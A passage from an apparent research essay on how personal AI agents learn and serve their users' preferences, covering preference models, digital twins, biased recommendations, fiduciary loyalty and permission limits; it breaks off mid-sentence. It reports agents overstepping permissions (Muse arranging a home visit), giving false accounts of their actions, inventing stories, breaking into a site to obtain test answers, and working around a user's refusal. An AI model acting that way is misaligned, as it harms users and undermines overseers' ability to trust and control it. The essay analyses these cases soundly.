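An agent can guard against error by combining the user's answers with what it knows about people in general. Suppose the weight people give to quiet averages 0.4, and the traveller's answers suggest 0.8 with a standard error of 0.2. If weights vary from person to person with a standard deviation of 0.1, and everything is normally distributed, Bayes' rule gives an estimate of 0.48, and the agent books the hotel above the bar. If the standard deviation is 0.3, the estimate is 0.68, and the agent books the hotel on the back street. The same answers can therefore lead to different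 bookings, depending on how much people vary. If her true weight is 0.8, the first booking is a mistake, although about a third more evidence of the same kind would correct the agent's choice.

The agent also benefits from accurate estimates of its own uncertainty. On PRISM, the shared model's probabilities differed from the actual frequencies by about 8 percentage points on average, and those from Lee and colleagues' model by about 3. This improvement in calibration may matter more to an assistant than the small gain in accuracy, because the agent can ask the user before booking when its estimated probability of being right is only 60 per cent.

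No set of weights can make up for a missing feature, as with the two restaurants that the agent couldn't tell apart by price and distance. If the developer's data come from people who never minded hills, f may have no feature for steepness. The agent would then not learn about the traveller's knee, however many questions she answered about hotels.

### Training on a population, then adjusting to one user

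An assistant that offers help unasked must judge when to speak. Xuan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *After Talking with 1,000 Personas*, train such an assistant in two stages. They first took 1,000 fictional adults from a collection modelled on United States census data. GPT-4.1 wrote a week of activities for each adult and responded as that person when an assistant proposed something. This produced about 100,000 examples, labelled with five kinds of preference: when to interrupt, which tasks matter, how much the assistant may do alone, how it should phrase things, and how it should adapt to the situation.

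In the first stage, a small language model learns from these examples to respond and to identify which kinds of preference matter. The second stage adjusts the model to one user on her phone. When she rejects a suggestion, the program compares the model's internal activity on that suggestion with its activity on her description of what she wanted. It adds the difference to the model's activity in later replies. The adjustment strengthens with repeated complaints and fades if she stops complaining.

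Xuan and colleagues tested the result on simulated users. They measured how often the assistant correctly chose between speaking and staying silent, and how highly, from 0 to 1, the users rated what it said.

| Training | Correct timing | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14% | 0.797 |
| Imitating suitable responses | 39% | 0.859 |
| Also identifying the relevant kinds of preference | 82% | 0.915 |

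The untrained model did much worse than a coin toss, presumably because it picked one of the two choices far more often than the other. Adjusting the trained model to each user raised correct timing to about 88 per cent, but in unfamiliar situations the improvement was small enough that it could be due to chance. Most of the benefit therefore came from learning about people in general. Increasing the number of fictional people from 10 to 100 improved performance, but increasing it from 100 to 1,000 did not, perhaps because the later ones mostly repeated the preferences of the earlier ones.

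The assistant may also have learned how GPT-4.1 imagines people. When Claude Sonnet 4 played the users, correct timing fell from 88 to 55 per cent, and with Llama 3.1 it fell to 40. In one study, 34 real participants chose the personalised response over an ordinary one in 62 per cent of comparisons. However, Xuan and colleagues had personalised those responses for fictional people, so the result shows that participants liked the general style, but it is little evidence of whether the assistant can predict an individual. In a second study, participants gave higher average ratings to an assistant that adapted to their own feedback over ten interactions. This evidence is encouraging but weak, because each group had only about 11 people.

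### Keeping notes about the user

A set of weights can't easily hold a fact such as "prefers tea when sleepy". *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (Liang, Kruk and colleagues, 2026) presents PAHF, a program that instead keeps short written notes about each user. Before acting, it searches for relevant notes. If it finds none and the request is ambiguous, it asks the user and saves the answer. If the user corrects it afterwards, it rewrites the most similar note or adds a new one.

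The researchers tested PAHF with simulated users on household errands for a robot and on shopping tasks where the agent chose one of three products or none. They gave the users unusual preferences so that the agents couldn't guess them from common sense. After the agents had learned these preferences, the researchers changed them and let the agents learn again. The table shows how often each agent succeeded on new tasks without further feedback.

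| Agent | Household, original preferences | Household, changed preferences | Shopping, original preferences | Shopping, changed preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No notes | 32% | 45% | 28% | 27% |
| Notes from questions only | 54% | 36% | 34% | 56% |
| Notes from corrections only | 68% | 68% | 39% | 67% |
| PAHF, with both | 71% | 69% | 41% | 70% |

In the household tasks, an agent that learned only by asking did worse after the change than an agent with no notes. It had a note for each situation, so nothing seemed ambiguous and it rarely asked again. The agent that treated the traveller's habitual clicks as her preferences stopped asking for the same reason. Corrections solve this because the user gives them whether or not the agent has doubts.

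Liang and colleagues also derive how many mistakes to expect. Suppose the user's preferences change K times over T tasks, a share γ of the tasks are ambiguous, and the agent asks k questions about each ambiguous one. If every question has m possible answers that divide the remaining possibilities evenly, the expected number of mistakes is at most proportional to

K + γ × T × m⁻ᵏ.

With 1,000 tasks, 200 of them ambiguous, three changes of preference, and two questions with four answers each, the number of mistakes comes to 3 + 200/16, or about 15. Without questions, mistakes would grow in proportion to the number of ambiguous tasks.

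The result requires the user to correct the first mistake after each change, and the agent to learn the right action from that correction. PAHF's simulated users reliably corrected mistakes, and in the shopping tasks they named the exact feature that was wrong. A traveller who is too polite to complain would not give the agent this feedback. Corrections also come after the agent has acted, which is acceptable for a cup of tea but too late if the agent has already sent an email telling the user's manager about her interview.

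### Inferring a person from her screen

An agent could note many things that its user may never mention. *Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (2025) describes a program that infers such things from screenshots. If they show someone switching between a document and a video, for example, it may infer that she "periodically views ice cream recipes while writing". It scores each statement from 1 to 10 by how much evidence supports it, and uses the score as its confidence. It compares each new statement with similar ones it already holds, then adds the new statement, discards it, or revises the old ones. According to the paper, the scores are well calibrated overall and tend to be cautious.

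A statement about recipes describes what the user did without explaining why. In *Behavior Latticing*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) try to infer her motives. Their program also starts with screenshots, which one language model turns into descriptions of what the user did. A second model groups descriptions from the same day that form a pattern or seem to conflict, and proposes a motive to explain each group. One description can belong to several groups. The program then repeats the process on the motives to link what happened on different days.

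Nine people let the program record their screens for at least four days. They then rated its conclusions and those of a general user model on a scale from −3 to 3.

| Statements from | "This statement about me is accurate" | "Reveals something important about who I am" |
|---|---|---|
| General user model | 1.72 | −0.37 |
| Behavior latticing | 1.30 | 1.17 |

The general user model identified one participant as an applicant to doctoral programmes. Zhao and colleagues' program inferred that she acted decisively when helping others but avoided decisions about her own career. The difference in depth was statistically significant but the difference in accuracy was not, although with nine participants the study could easily have missed a real loss of accuracy.

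People can rate a description of themselves as accurate even when it would fit almost anyone. In 1949, the psychologist Bertram Forer reported that students rated a personality sketch as a very good description of themselves, although he had given them all the same one. Zhao's participants rated only statements about themselves. If they had also rated how well statements about other participants described them, the results would show how much the program had learned about each person and how much would fit almost anyone who uses a computer for work.

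Zhao and colleagues then gave the inferred motives to an agent and had 12 other people rate the actions it proposed. On a scale from 1 to 7, its proposals scored 4.60 for addressing the person's underlying needs, compared with 3.84 for those of an agent that knew only about the task. Both agents' proposals scored 4.87 for immediate usefulness. These ratings are better evidence than the ratings of the statements, because the participants compared two proposals for the same piece of work.

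Some conclusions were wrong because the four days of screenshots were not typical. One woman's were taken during a spring break, and the program described her as she was that week. The program also concluded that a man's evenings cooking with friends were a problem for his research. He agreed that the two competed for his time but not that he should cook less, which was the program's own judgment and not something the screenshots could show.

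### How well do people predict each other?

A prediction that is right 60 or 70 per cent of the time is hard to judge without a comparison. Medicine offers one, because relatives often have to decide for patients who can't speak for themselves. *The Accuracy of Surrogate Decision Makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) reviewed 16 studies in which patients said what treatment they would want in hypothetical situations and their chosen or legal representatives tried to predict the answers. Across nearly 20,000 pairs of answers, the representatives were right 68 per cent of the time. They did no better when the patient had chosen them or had discussed treatment with them beforehand.

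So a wife or son who has known a patient for decades still mispredicts the patient's treatment wishes about one time in three. This seems to be partly because people consult their own wishes. Fagerlin, Ditto and colleagues (2001), in *Projection in Surrogate Decisions About Life-Sustaining Medical Treatments*, found that representatives' predictions were closer to what they would want for themselves than to what the patient wanted.

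Shalowitz and colleagues later proposed predicting a patient's choice from the choices of similar people. In *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (2007), they tested a simple rule, which assumes that people want treatment if it offers at least a 1 per cent chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate again. The rule predicted patients' choices about as well as their relatives did, even though it used no information about the individual patient. In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (2024), Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues suggest going further by training a language model on what the patient has written.

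Critics object that even when such a predictor correctly predicts that a patient would refuse treatment, "people like her usually refuse" isn't her reason for refusing. The objection has less force for booking a hotel than for deciding whether to put someone on a ventilator. But it does apply when an agent writes in a traveller's name, because her colleagues will assume the reasons in the message are hers.

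The success of the simple rule also shows that overall accuracy is a poor measure of how well anyone knows a person. Suppose 70 of 100 users would accept an invitation and 30 would decline. An agent that always accepts is right 70 per cent of the time without using any information about them. A second agent correctly identifies 20 of the 30 who would decline, but wrongly declines for 15 of the others. It is right for 75 users, only five more than the first agent, but these include two thirds of the people the first agent always gets wrong. Its predictions correlate with the users' answers at about 0.43, while the first agent's predictions never vary and so can't distinguish one user from another.

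### Digital twins

In this research, a digital twin is a language model that uses information about a person to answer questions as that person would. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each and gave a model the transcripts. The model matched people's answers to a large social survey about 69 per cent of the time. When the same people were asked again two weeks later, they matched their own earlier answers 81 per cent of the time. The twins were therefore 85 per cent as accurate as the people themselves. This relative score is arguably fairer than the raw 69 per cent, since no agent can be expected to predict answers that a person gives at random.

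Peng, Toubia and colleagues (2025) gave digital twins a harder test in *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities for Further Improvement*. They built each twin from a person's answers to hundreds of earlier questions, then put both the twins and the people through 19 new studies with 164 measured outcomes. The correlation between a person's answers and their twin's averaged only about 0.2, less than half the second agent's correlation in the invitations example. The twins' answers also varied less than people's did. Detailed personal information helped predict how people would differ from one another, but it did little to improve predictions of a given person's exact answer.

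The two results are compatible. Many survey questions have a popular answer, so a twin can match most of a person's answers mostly by repeating what similar people tend to say. The twins in the later study were also more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views. An agent that relied on a twin would therefore tend to serve unusual users worst, and they have the most to gain from an agent that knows them personally.

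The two studies used survey answers and treatment choices, which are stated preferences about situations that somebody else has described. The traveller's agent has to recognise a situation for itself before it can work out what she would want in it, so neither study measured what an assistant most needs to predict.

### Choosing the right record for the occasion

People often want different things in different situations. *CUPID* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models can tell which preference applies. In one example, a researcher wants a paper to emphasise classical methods when she writes with Dr Chen, who has argued with her about this, and computational methods when she writes with Dr Park, who favours them. The model reads eight earlier conversations in which a simulated user revealed such preferences through her complaints, then has to infer what she will want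 when she makes a new request. Human checkers confirmed that the conversations contained the necessary evidence.

Kim and colleagues broke each preference into separate requirements and tested how well ten models from 2024 and early 2025 could infer them from 756 histories. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, found 65 per cent of the user's actual requirements (recall), and 49 per cent of the requirements it inferred were correct (precision). When it received only the conversations about the relevant situation, recall rose to 85 per cent and precision to 70 per cent. Much of the difficulty therefore lay in finding the right conversations, which would presumably be harder in longer records. Newer models may well do better.

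Kim and colleagues examined 50 of the worst answers from each of two models. In 86 per cent of DeepSeek-R1's, the model had applied a preference from the wrong situation. Llama 3.1 made that mistake in 40 per cent of its 50, and in half it had guessed the preference from the new request. When the models knew the user's actual preference, nearly all of them wrote replies that satisfied it well.

Summaries of the earlier conversations helped the weakest model a great deal but slightly lowered the scores of the models that reasoned at length before answering. The summaries mostly helped models find more of the user's requirements, but did little to help them tell which ones applied. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) similarly finds that user profiles contain valuable information, but that simply adding them to a model's input doesn't reliably improve its predictions.

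A factorised model, which separates a user's preferences from the effects of the situation, can adapt to a new situation without relearning the user. Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025) argue in *Context Matters* that a change of situation usually alters how important a feature is but not the underlying preference. For example, a robot should keep further away from a stove when it is hot, but the user's preference for safety over speed stays the same. In a study with 12 people, participants taught a robot their own preferences using the paper's factorised model.

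For the traveller, the agent could multiply her weight for quiet by 1 on the night before her talk and by 0.2 on the night after, without changing the weight itself. The researcher's case is harder because she wants opposite things from her two papers, and changing the importance of "classical methods" can't turn liking them into disliking them. But she may have one steady preference, to avoid arguing with whichever colleague she is writing with. An agent that had inferred this could also make a sensible guess about what she would want when writing with a third colleague, if it knew what that colleague thought of classical methods.

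On ten earlier trips, the traveller let her agent tell her manager exactly where she was staying and why. Those records support giving a full answer when the manager asks about Saturday. The only record that counts against it is an email from another employer, which doesn't mention her manager.

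## Whether an agent that knows more about its user serves the user better

Suppose the agent answers the manager's question about Saturday, and the manager finds out about the interview. The traveller can see the damage but not its cause, because three different causes could produce the same message. The agent may have wrongly believed that her manager already knew. It may have known the interview was a secret but sent the wrong draft. Or her employer may have supplied the agent and set it up to report staff who are looking for other jobs.

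Knowing more about the user would reliably prevent only the wrong belief. Sending the wrong draft is a mistake in execution, and preventing it requires more careful software. An agent that reports to her employer serves a purpose other than hers, and knowing more about her lets it report more.

### Two incidents from 2026

In November 2026, an agent used a photo of investor Matt Smith's shopping list to buy his groceries, and 72 eggs arrived at his house. Landymore (2026), in *AI Agent Can’t Explain Why It Randomly Ordered its Human Meat Proxy*, reports that the agent first suggested it had misread the line for eggs. The list had no such line, and the agent then said it had added the eggs for no reason.

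This was a mistake in execution. Nothing suggests that the agent added the eggs because of a belief about how much Smith wanted to eat, so a better understanding of his tastes would probably not have stopped it. Knowing how many eggs he usually buys might have helped it catch the error at checkout. The agent's first explanation was also false, so a user can't reliably diagnose a failure by asking the agent what happened.

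The other incident involved Muse, Meta's agent. In late September, Matt Robb, who reviews consumer technology in Toronto, let it sell a keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. Muse agreed on a price, gave the buyer Robb's home address and arranged a pickup. *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house* (Sataua, 2026) reports that when the buyer arrived late at night, Muse sent "Yep, I'm here!" from Robb's account. Robb was out and knew nothing about the visit.

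It was unclear at first whether Muse had exceeded its permissions, as *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* (Sood, 2026) noted a few days later. *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Robb had allowed Muse to reply to Marketplace messages but expected it to ask him again before anyone visited. Muse's error was therefore mainly a wrong belief about its user. It knew where Robb lived but not what he thought he had agreed to. If it had not known his address, the buyer could not have turned up at his door. The message saying he was at home looks more like a mistake in execution, since Muse apparently sent it without checking.

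Neither agent seems to have been working for anybody else. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July to find the answers to a test are a clearer case of serving another end, a score, but they weren't personal assistants. A single incident will rarely show that an assistant is serving an end other than its user's. If it books an expensive hotel, a commission may have influenced it, or it may have overestimated how much the user cares about comfort. To find out which, somebody has to change what the agent knows, or who profits, and see whether its choices change.

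### Dearer recommendations for wealthier users

In *Et Tu, Brute?*, Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026) ran about 325,000 experiments. They asked 13 agents, each running on a different language model, to recommend flights from Denver to Chicago, health insurance plans and doctoral programmes in computer science. Each catalogue had 200 options at fixed prices, with flights ranging from $91 to $883 and insurance from $85 to $1,350 a month.

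The 32 invented users were all called Alex. They differed in wealth, employment, health, recent life events and neighbourhood. Every combination appeared once, so each wealthy user had a poorer counterpart who was otherwise the same. For flights, each user made four requests: any flight, the cheapest, the most comfortable, and one under $200. The agent recommended five options for each request. The researchers subtracted the average price of the flights recommended to poorer users from the average for wealthy users.

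They repeated this under 14 conditions. In one, the agent knew nothing about the user, and in another it had her whole profile in its instructions. In six, it could look up her profile, either in full or with one of the five attributes blocked. In the other six, it had an inbox of ten emails and could open all of them, none of them, or at most eight, six, four or two. A wealthy user's emails had the same subject lines as a poorer user's but different contents. Under "Your Annual Tax Filing", for example, one listed capital gains of $847,000 and the other an income of $31,400. Nobody told the agents to consider wealth.

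Eight of the 13 models recommended more expensive options to wealthier users in every category where they produced enough valid results. The table lists five of the models and gives the dollar difference for flights, averaged over the four requests.

| What the agent could see | Claude Opus 4.8 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5-nano |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full profile | 198 | 177 | 107 | 92 | 13 |
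| Profile without finances | 4 | 17 | −11 | −1 | −2 |
| Profile without employment | 224 | 197 | 117 | 123 | 25 |
| All ten emails | 59 | 91 | 23 | 41 | 5 |
| Two emails | 248 | 175 | 68 | 149 | 13 |
| Subject lines only | −2 | −1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

With the full profile, Claude Opus 4.8 had the largest effect overall. For wealthy users, it also recommended insurance costing $284 more a month and doctoral programmes costing about $3,500 more a year. GPT-5-nano looked up the user's finances in 87 per cent of trials but hardly changed its flight recommendations, so an agent can retrieve information about its user's wealth without acting on it.

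The gap was often bigger when agents opened only two emails than when they opened all ten. Priyanshu and colleagues suggest that the agents read about money first and that later emails weakened the impression this made. When limited to two emails, Gemini 2.5 Flash opened the two about finances 97 per cent of the time. A user who limits how much her agent reads may leave it with a more lopsided picture of her.

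Blocking the financial attribute almost eliminated the gap, but the experiment's design guaranteed a result close to this. Once the agent can't see their finances, a wealthy user and her poorer counterpart look identical to it, so it has no basis for treating them differently. In real life, an agent could infer a user's wealth from other facts, such as being an executive in an expensive neighbourhood, because such people are usually well off. The low figures show that the measurements were sound, but they're weak evidence that hiding a bank balance would protect anyone.

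Blocking the other attributes didn't help much and sometimes made things worse. Hiding the user's employment from GPT-5.5 raised its gap for insurance from $122 to $171 a month. The agent presumably gave more weight to the user's finances because it had one fewer fact to consider.

### Do wealthier people simply want dearer options?

Most of these differences have an innocent explanation, which is that people with more money pay more, on average, for direct flights and better insurance. If a user says only "Find me a flight", her wealth is evidence about what she would like, and an agent that ignored it would serve many people worse. Priyanshu and colleagues accept this. They measured prices rather than satisfaction, and wealthy users might well have preferred the more expensive tickets.

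The effect was larger for wealthy users than for poorer ones. Compared with an agent that knew nothing about the user, an agent with personal information recommended flights that cost $85 more for wealthy users and $51 less for poorer ones. Its insurance recommendations cost $172 more for wealthy users but only $14 less for poorer ones, and the $14 difference could be due to chance. But an agent that knows nothing about its user may already favour cheap options, which leaves it little room to go lower. The imbalance is therefore only weak evidence against the innocent explanation.

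Requests for the cheapest flight are better evidence, because the five cheapest flights are the same for everybody. Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended flights averaging $336 to wealthy users and $128 to poorer ones, a gap of $208. The gap was $21 for GPT-5 and $20 for Claude Opus 4.8. The agents rarely mentioned weighing anything against price. In one run, a user asked for the most affordable fare to Chicago. The agent read three emails about finance and recommended a $601 business-class seat when a $91 ticket was available.

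The innocent explanation fails completely for one model, which Google has since replaced, and falls about $20 short for two others. It may well explain most of what Claude Opus 4.8 did, although that model had the largest gap overall.

Priyanshu and colleagues suspect that the agents took "cheapest" to mean the cheapest option suitable for someone with the user's income. A $200 limit left less to interpret and nearly closed the gap for most of the capable models, though not for Gemini 2.5 Flash. A user who wants a cheap ticket should probably set a price limit for her agent.

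An agent that misinterprets "cheapest" has a wrong belief about the user. Priyanshu and colleagues call the pattern "adversarial delegation", which suggests something more hostile, but the agents gained nothing from a more expensive ticket and the researchers make no claim about the agents' intentions. The results show that knowing more about a user can make an agent worse at following that user's plain instructions. Under Blackwell's theorem, finer perception never makes an ideal agent worse off, but these agents were not ideal, since an ideal agent would have ignored the tax return.

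### When the shop has a say

The agents in that experiment chose from a plain catalogue, whereas real shops design their pages to sell. For *The Behavioral Fabric of LLM-Powered GUI Agents*, Gebreegziabher, Yoo and colleagues (2026) built six kinds of mock website, including a shop modelled on Amazon and a flight search modelled on Google's. They gave four web agents 14 tasks, such as buying headphones or renting a car. In some runs, the instructions described a value the user held, such as frugality or tradition. In others, the instructions included a more concrete preference, such as vegan food, or no information about the user.

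This information affected what the agents did. Agents acting for a user who valued tradition looked for family-owned cafés, and those acting for one who cared about nature and other people's welfare chose organic milk. But the agents stopped looking much sooner on the six tasks where some items carried badges for discounts, bestsellers or popular choices. When the instructions included a value, GPT-4o took 2.6 steps on average with badges and 5.9 without, and Claude Opus 4 took 3.4 and 6.4. The difference was smaller for OpenAI's Operator and could be due to chance. The tasks themselves may explain some of the overall gap, although it remained when the researchers controlled for the type of task.

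Agents buying headphones for a frugal user consistently chose the first pair with a discount badge, even when comparable pairs without a badge cost less, and then described the choice as frugal. An agent might also say it would look for a long-established café, then filter for ratings above four stars and pick the first result. Gebreegziabher and colleagues conclude that such cues often overrode the user's values, but they don't give an overall rate, and all four agents date from 2025 or earlier.

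These agents knew from their instructions that the user was frugal, and they bought a discounted pair of headphones, as they intended. The purchase served the shop, even though nobody had corrupted the agents. Knowing that its user is frugal is of little use to an agent that accepts the seller's idea of a bargain.

Without any information about the user, the agents mostly chose cheap or highly rated products. All the milk and headphones they bought were among the cheapest 40 per cent available. This supports the suspicion that agents choose low-priced products by default, and that knowing a user's wealth mainly leads them to choose more expensive ones.

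### Do users notice how well an agent represents them?

The frugal user would have been told she had a bargain, and she might have believed it. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) provides some evidence on how easily people can judge an agent's work. In December 2025, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, set up a market for 69 of its employees, each with a budget of $100. Claude interviewed each of them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell. Agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals without consulting them again. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees later exchanged the actual goods.

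Anthropic ran the market four times, but only one run's deals were carried out. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's best model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a weaker model. Opus agents sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku agents and bought it for $2.45 less, a substantial difference when the median price was $12. With the same buyer and seller, a broken folding bike sold for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did.

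People didn't seem to notice the difference. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one of the mixed runs and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's after seeing both. If they had all chosen at random, a split at least that uneven would have occurred about a third of the time.

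They were not necessarily bad judges, since someone who really wanted a particular book may have cared more about getting it than about overpaying by two dollars. But they could compare four sets of results. An ordinary user sees only one, so she is even less likely to discover that a better agent would have saved her money.

Both models worked from the same interviews, so the stronger agents didn't do better by knowing more about their users. Users who told their agents to bargain hard also set higher asking prices, and once Anthropic accounted for that, the instruction made no significant difference to final prices. Negotiating skill seems to have mattered more than instructions on how to negotiate.

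One agent predicted its user's taste perfectly but bought him a snowboard identical to one he already owned, because it didn't know he had it. Another agent, while arranging for its user to spend a day with a colleague's dog, made up a story about moving into a new home. Anthropic suspects the agent was playing the part of a person online, which might also explain why Muse told a buyer that Robb was in.

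### Loyalty as a legal duty

If users can't easily tell when an agent serves them badly, they need some other assurance. Clients often can't judge their lawyers, and patients often can't judge their doctors, so the law imposes fiduciary duties on people who have power over another person's affairs. The central duty is loyalty, which requires a fiduciary to act for the other person's benefit and not to profit from the position without that person's informed consent.

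Courts have applied this strictly. In the English case *Keech v Sandford* (1726), a trustee held the lease of a market for a child. The landlord refused to renew it for the child, so the trustee took the new lease himself. The court made him give up the lease and his profits, even though the child couldn't have had the lease. The judge worried that if trustees could benefit this way, few would try hard to renew leases for their beneficiaries.

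The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American law, separates an agent's duty of loyalty from the duties to take care and to stay within one's authority. The failures described above fall into much the same categories. A human assistant who bought 72 eggs by accident would have been careless. One who gave out Robb's address might have exceeded their authority, which depends on what an agent reasonably believes the principal wants. Only the informer supplied by the traveller's employer would have been disloyal.

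Knowledge can't replace loyalty, because a disloyal agent can use what it knows against the user. Suppose a hotel gives a traveller's agent a share of what she spends on her room and lets the agent set the price. The agent can make one offer, and it thinks her limit is equally likely to be €150 or €180. She will certainly accept €150, while an offer of €180 brings in only €90 on average, so the agent offers €150. If it first learns from her mail that her limit is €180, it charges her €30 more. An agent working for her would use the same fact only to decide when to reject a price.

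Lawyers disagree about how to apply this duty to software. The *Restatement* treats a computer program as an instrument of the person who uses it, so the program can't owe anyone loyalty. Jack Balkin, in *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016), proposed that companies that collect people's data should owe those people duties much like those of doctors and lawyers. Lina Khan and David Pozen replied in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019) that such companies already owe duties to their shareholders, and that a company that earns its money from users' attention can't easily be loyal to those users as well. Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog, in *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2021), would forbid companies from designing products or using data in ways that conflict with the best interests of the people who trust them.

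These proposals mostly predate agents that spend money, but Ian Ayres and Balkin consider AI agents directly in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents without Intentions* (2024). They argue that because AI programs have no intentions, the law should hold an agent's behaviour to an objective standard and hold the people and companies that build and use it responsible. Under that standard, a court could judge the $601 ticket by asking whether a competent travel agent, asked for the cheapest fare, would have recommended it, without having to decide why the AI agent did.

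Khan and Pozen's objection will matter more if agents start earning money from what their users buy. Muse carries no advertising, but Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, told Axios that the company was exploring commercial opportunities that could bring in more revenue. Earning commissions would not necessarily make Muse disloyal, since a human agent may take a commission if the client knows and agrees. But a notice in the terms of service would hardly help a user tell which of Muse's recommendations a commission had affected.

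### What an agent's knowledge exposes

Even a perfectly loyal agent has to hold a great deal of private information. Veronica Rivera of Georgia Tech compares using one to handing somebody "your keys and a to-do list". How much the agent can help or harm depends on what access the user gives it. Ebrahim Bagheri of the University of Toronto notes that an agent with access to a credit card can read the card's entire transaction history within seconds. The user can withdraw access later but can't take back what the agent has already seen. Sataua reports that users of OpenAI's agent can stop it from sharing memories with ChatGPT, but they have to request deletion of anything already shared.

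Some of that information is about other people. The traveller's emails include her sister's new address and mention her colleague's allergy, and neither person agreed to let an agent read those details.

Priyanshu and colleagues assess such cases by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's standard of contextual integrity, under which a flow of information respects privacy if it fits the setting in which the person first shared it. By this standard, if a user writes to an adviser about her pension, an agent that uses that information to choose her flight breaches her privacy, even if she likes the flight. This standard seems too strict for a personal assistant. The traveller's knee appointment was a medical matter, but she would probably be glad if her agent remembered it when choosing a hotel. Whether a particular use is welcome depends on her, so an agent needs to understand her fairly well to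 respect her privacy.

A detailed model of a person could also help an agent manipulate her. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Francesco Salvi and colleagues had 900 people debate either another person or GPT-4. When the researchers gave GPT-4 a few facts about its opponent, such as age, education and political affiliation, it was more likely than a human debater to move the opponent towards its side. Without those facts, it did about as well as a human. But *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (2025), a study of nearly 77,000 people by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, found that personalising arguments had a much smaller effect. It increased persuasion by less than one percentage point, and the way developers trained and instructed the models mattered far more.

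The larger study is better evidence about political arguments with strangers. A personal assistant differs because it knows its user's habits as well as her opinions, and it often chooses when to ask her something. If an agent has learned that she approves almost anything after eleven at night, it can wait until then to ask and doesn't need a persuasive argument.

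## Acting for a user who is only partly understood

An agent can exploit its user's late-night habit only if it decides when to ask her. A designer could have it ask at breakfast instead, or stop it from making payments, without knowing anything more about her. Such limits reduce the damage that an agent can do when it understands its user poorly. Every agent needs some limits, because an agent that decides whatever comes up would have to agree with her about almost everything.

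### Restricting what the agent can do

Shapiro and Gervasio advise specifying what an agent may do separately from what it should prefer, an idea that comes from Shapiro and Langley, who called it the separation hypothesis in 2002. The permitted actions stay fixed, and learning or advice from the user changes only how the agent ranks them. Chess programs work this way, since the rules determine the legal moves and a scoring function compares them.

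The researchers tested the idea with Icarus, a programming language for agents that must react to changing situations. In their simulator, an Icarus program drove one of several hundred cars on a three-lane loop of motorway. The program checked a list of situations in order. If a collision was imminent, the car braked. If a slower car was ahead, it could change lanes, slow down or keep its speed, but not speed up. The car's reward affected its behavior only when the program allowed more than one action.

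They then trained four drivers with the same program and different rewards.

| Driver | What its reward counted | What it learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Airport | A penalty for missing its target speed | Followed other cars closely |
| Safe | A penalty for short times to impact, ahead or behind | Kept the largest distance and strayed furthest from its target speed |
| Goldfish | A penalty for every change of speed or lane | Followed most closely and cut in least often |
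| Reckless | A bonus for near misses and a penalty for missing its target speed | Sought out near-collisions |

The reckless driver is the most interesting example for a personal assistant. No passenger would want a driver with that reward, yet it never rammed the car in front, because the program always braked in time. Similarly, an agent that can't spend more than £200 on a flight can't buy a £600 ticket, whatever it believes about the user's wealth.

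Restricting the actions also made the Icarus program learn roughly a hundred times faster than a standard design that allowed every feasible action in every situation. The standard design had more than 20,000 pairs of situations and actions to learn about, and the Icarus program had 24. The researchers had expected the Icarus program to end up with a lower score, because the restrictions might exclude the best way to drive, but it was still ahead after 250,000 steps. Fast learning matters even more for an assistant that has only twenty trips to learn from.

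The main objection is that somebody has to know which actions to permit. Braking before a collision is right for every driver, but few rules about correspondence are right for everyone. Permission to send email covers both a thank-you note and a reply that reveals the job interview. A rule against mentioning the interview helps only if the agent can tell which sentences would give it away.

Users could write the rules themselves, but those rules may not be useful. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an assistant through a simulated day. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were part of what the user had asked for. The other seven, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond it. One group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for each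 of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information. Another group decided on each action as it came up.

The group with rules blocked 40 per cent of the unrequested actions, compared with 60 per cent for the group without them. The rule-writers chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when the assistant did ask, they approved two thirds of the unrequested actions. One difficulty is that a category such as spending covers both the airport ride the user requested and the lounge pass she didn't. But even for private information, where "never" would have been the perfect rule in the simulated day, only 10 of 35 people chose it. They had to choose without knowing what the assistant would try to do.

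The software also has to identify which rule applies. Yan's program for sorting an agent's tools into such categories let through 14 per cent of the tools that a "never" rule should have stopped. An agent may also try to get round a refusal. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, one interviewee refused several requests, watched the agent try another approach, and couldn't tell whether it was still respecting the limit.

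### Asking for approval

An agent that must get approval can propose a doubtful action without knowing whether the user would object, or why. Suppose an action has a 70 per cent chance of being worth 10 to the user and a 30 per cent chance of being worth −20. If the agent acts without asking, the expected value is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1. If the user reviews the action first and always judges correctly, she approves it when it is worth 10 and rejects it when it is worth −20, so the expected value is 0.7 × 10 = 7.

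Now suppose she makes the wrong decision with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. Review is then worth

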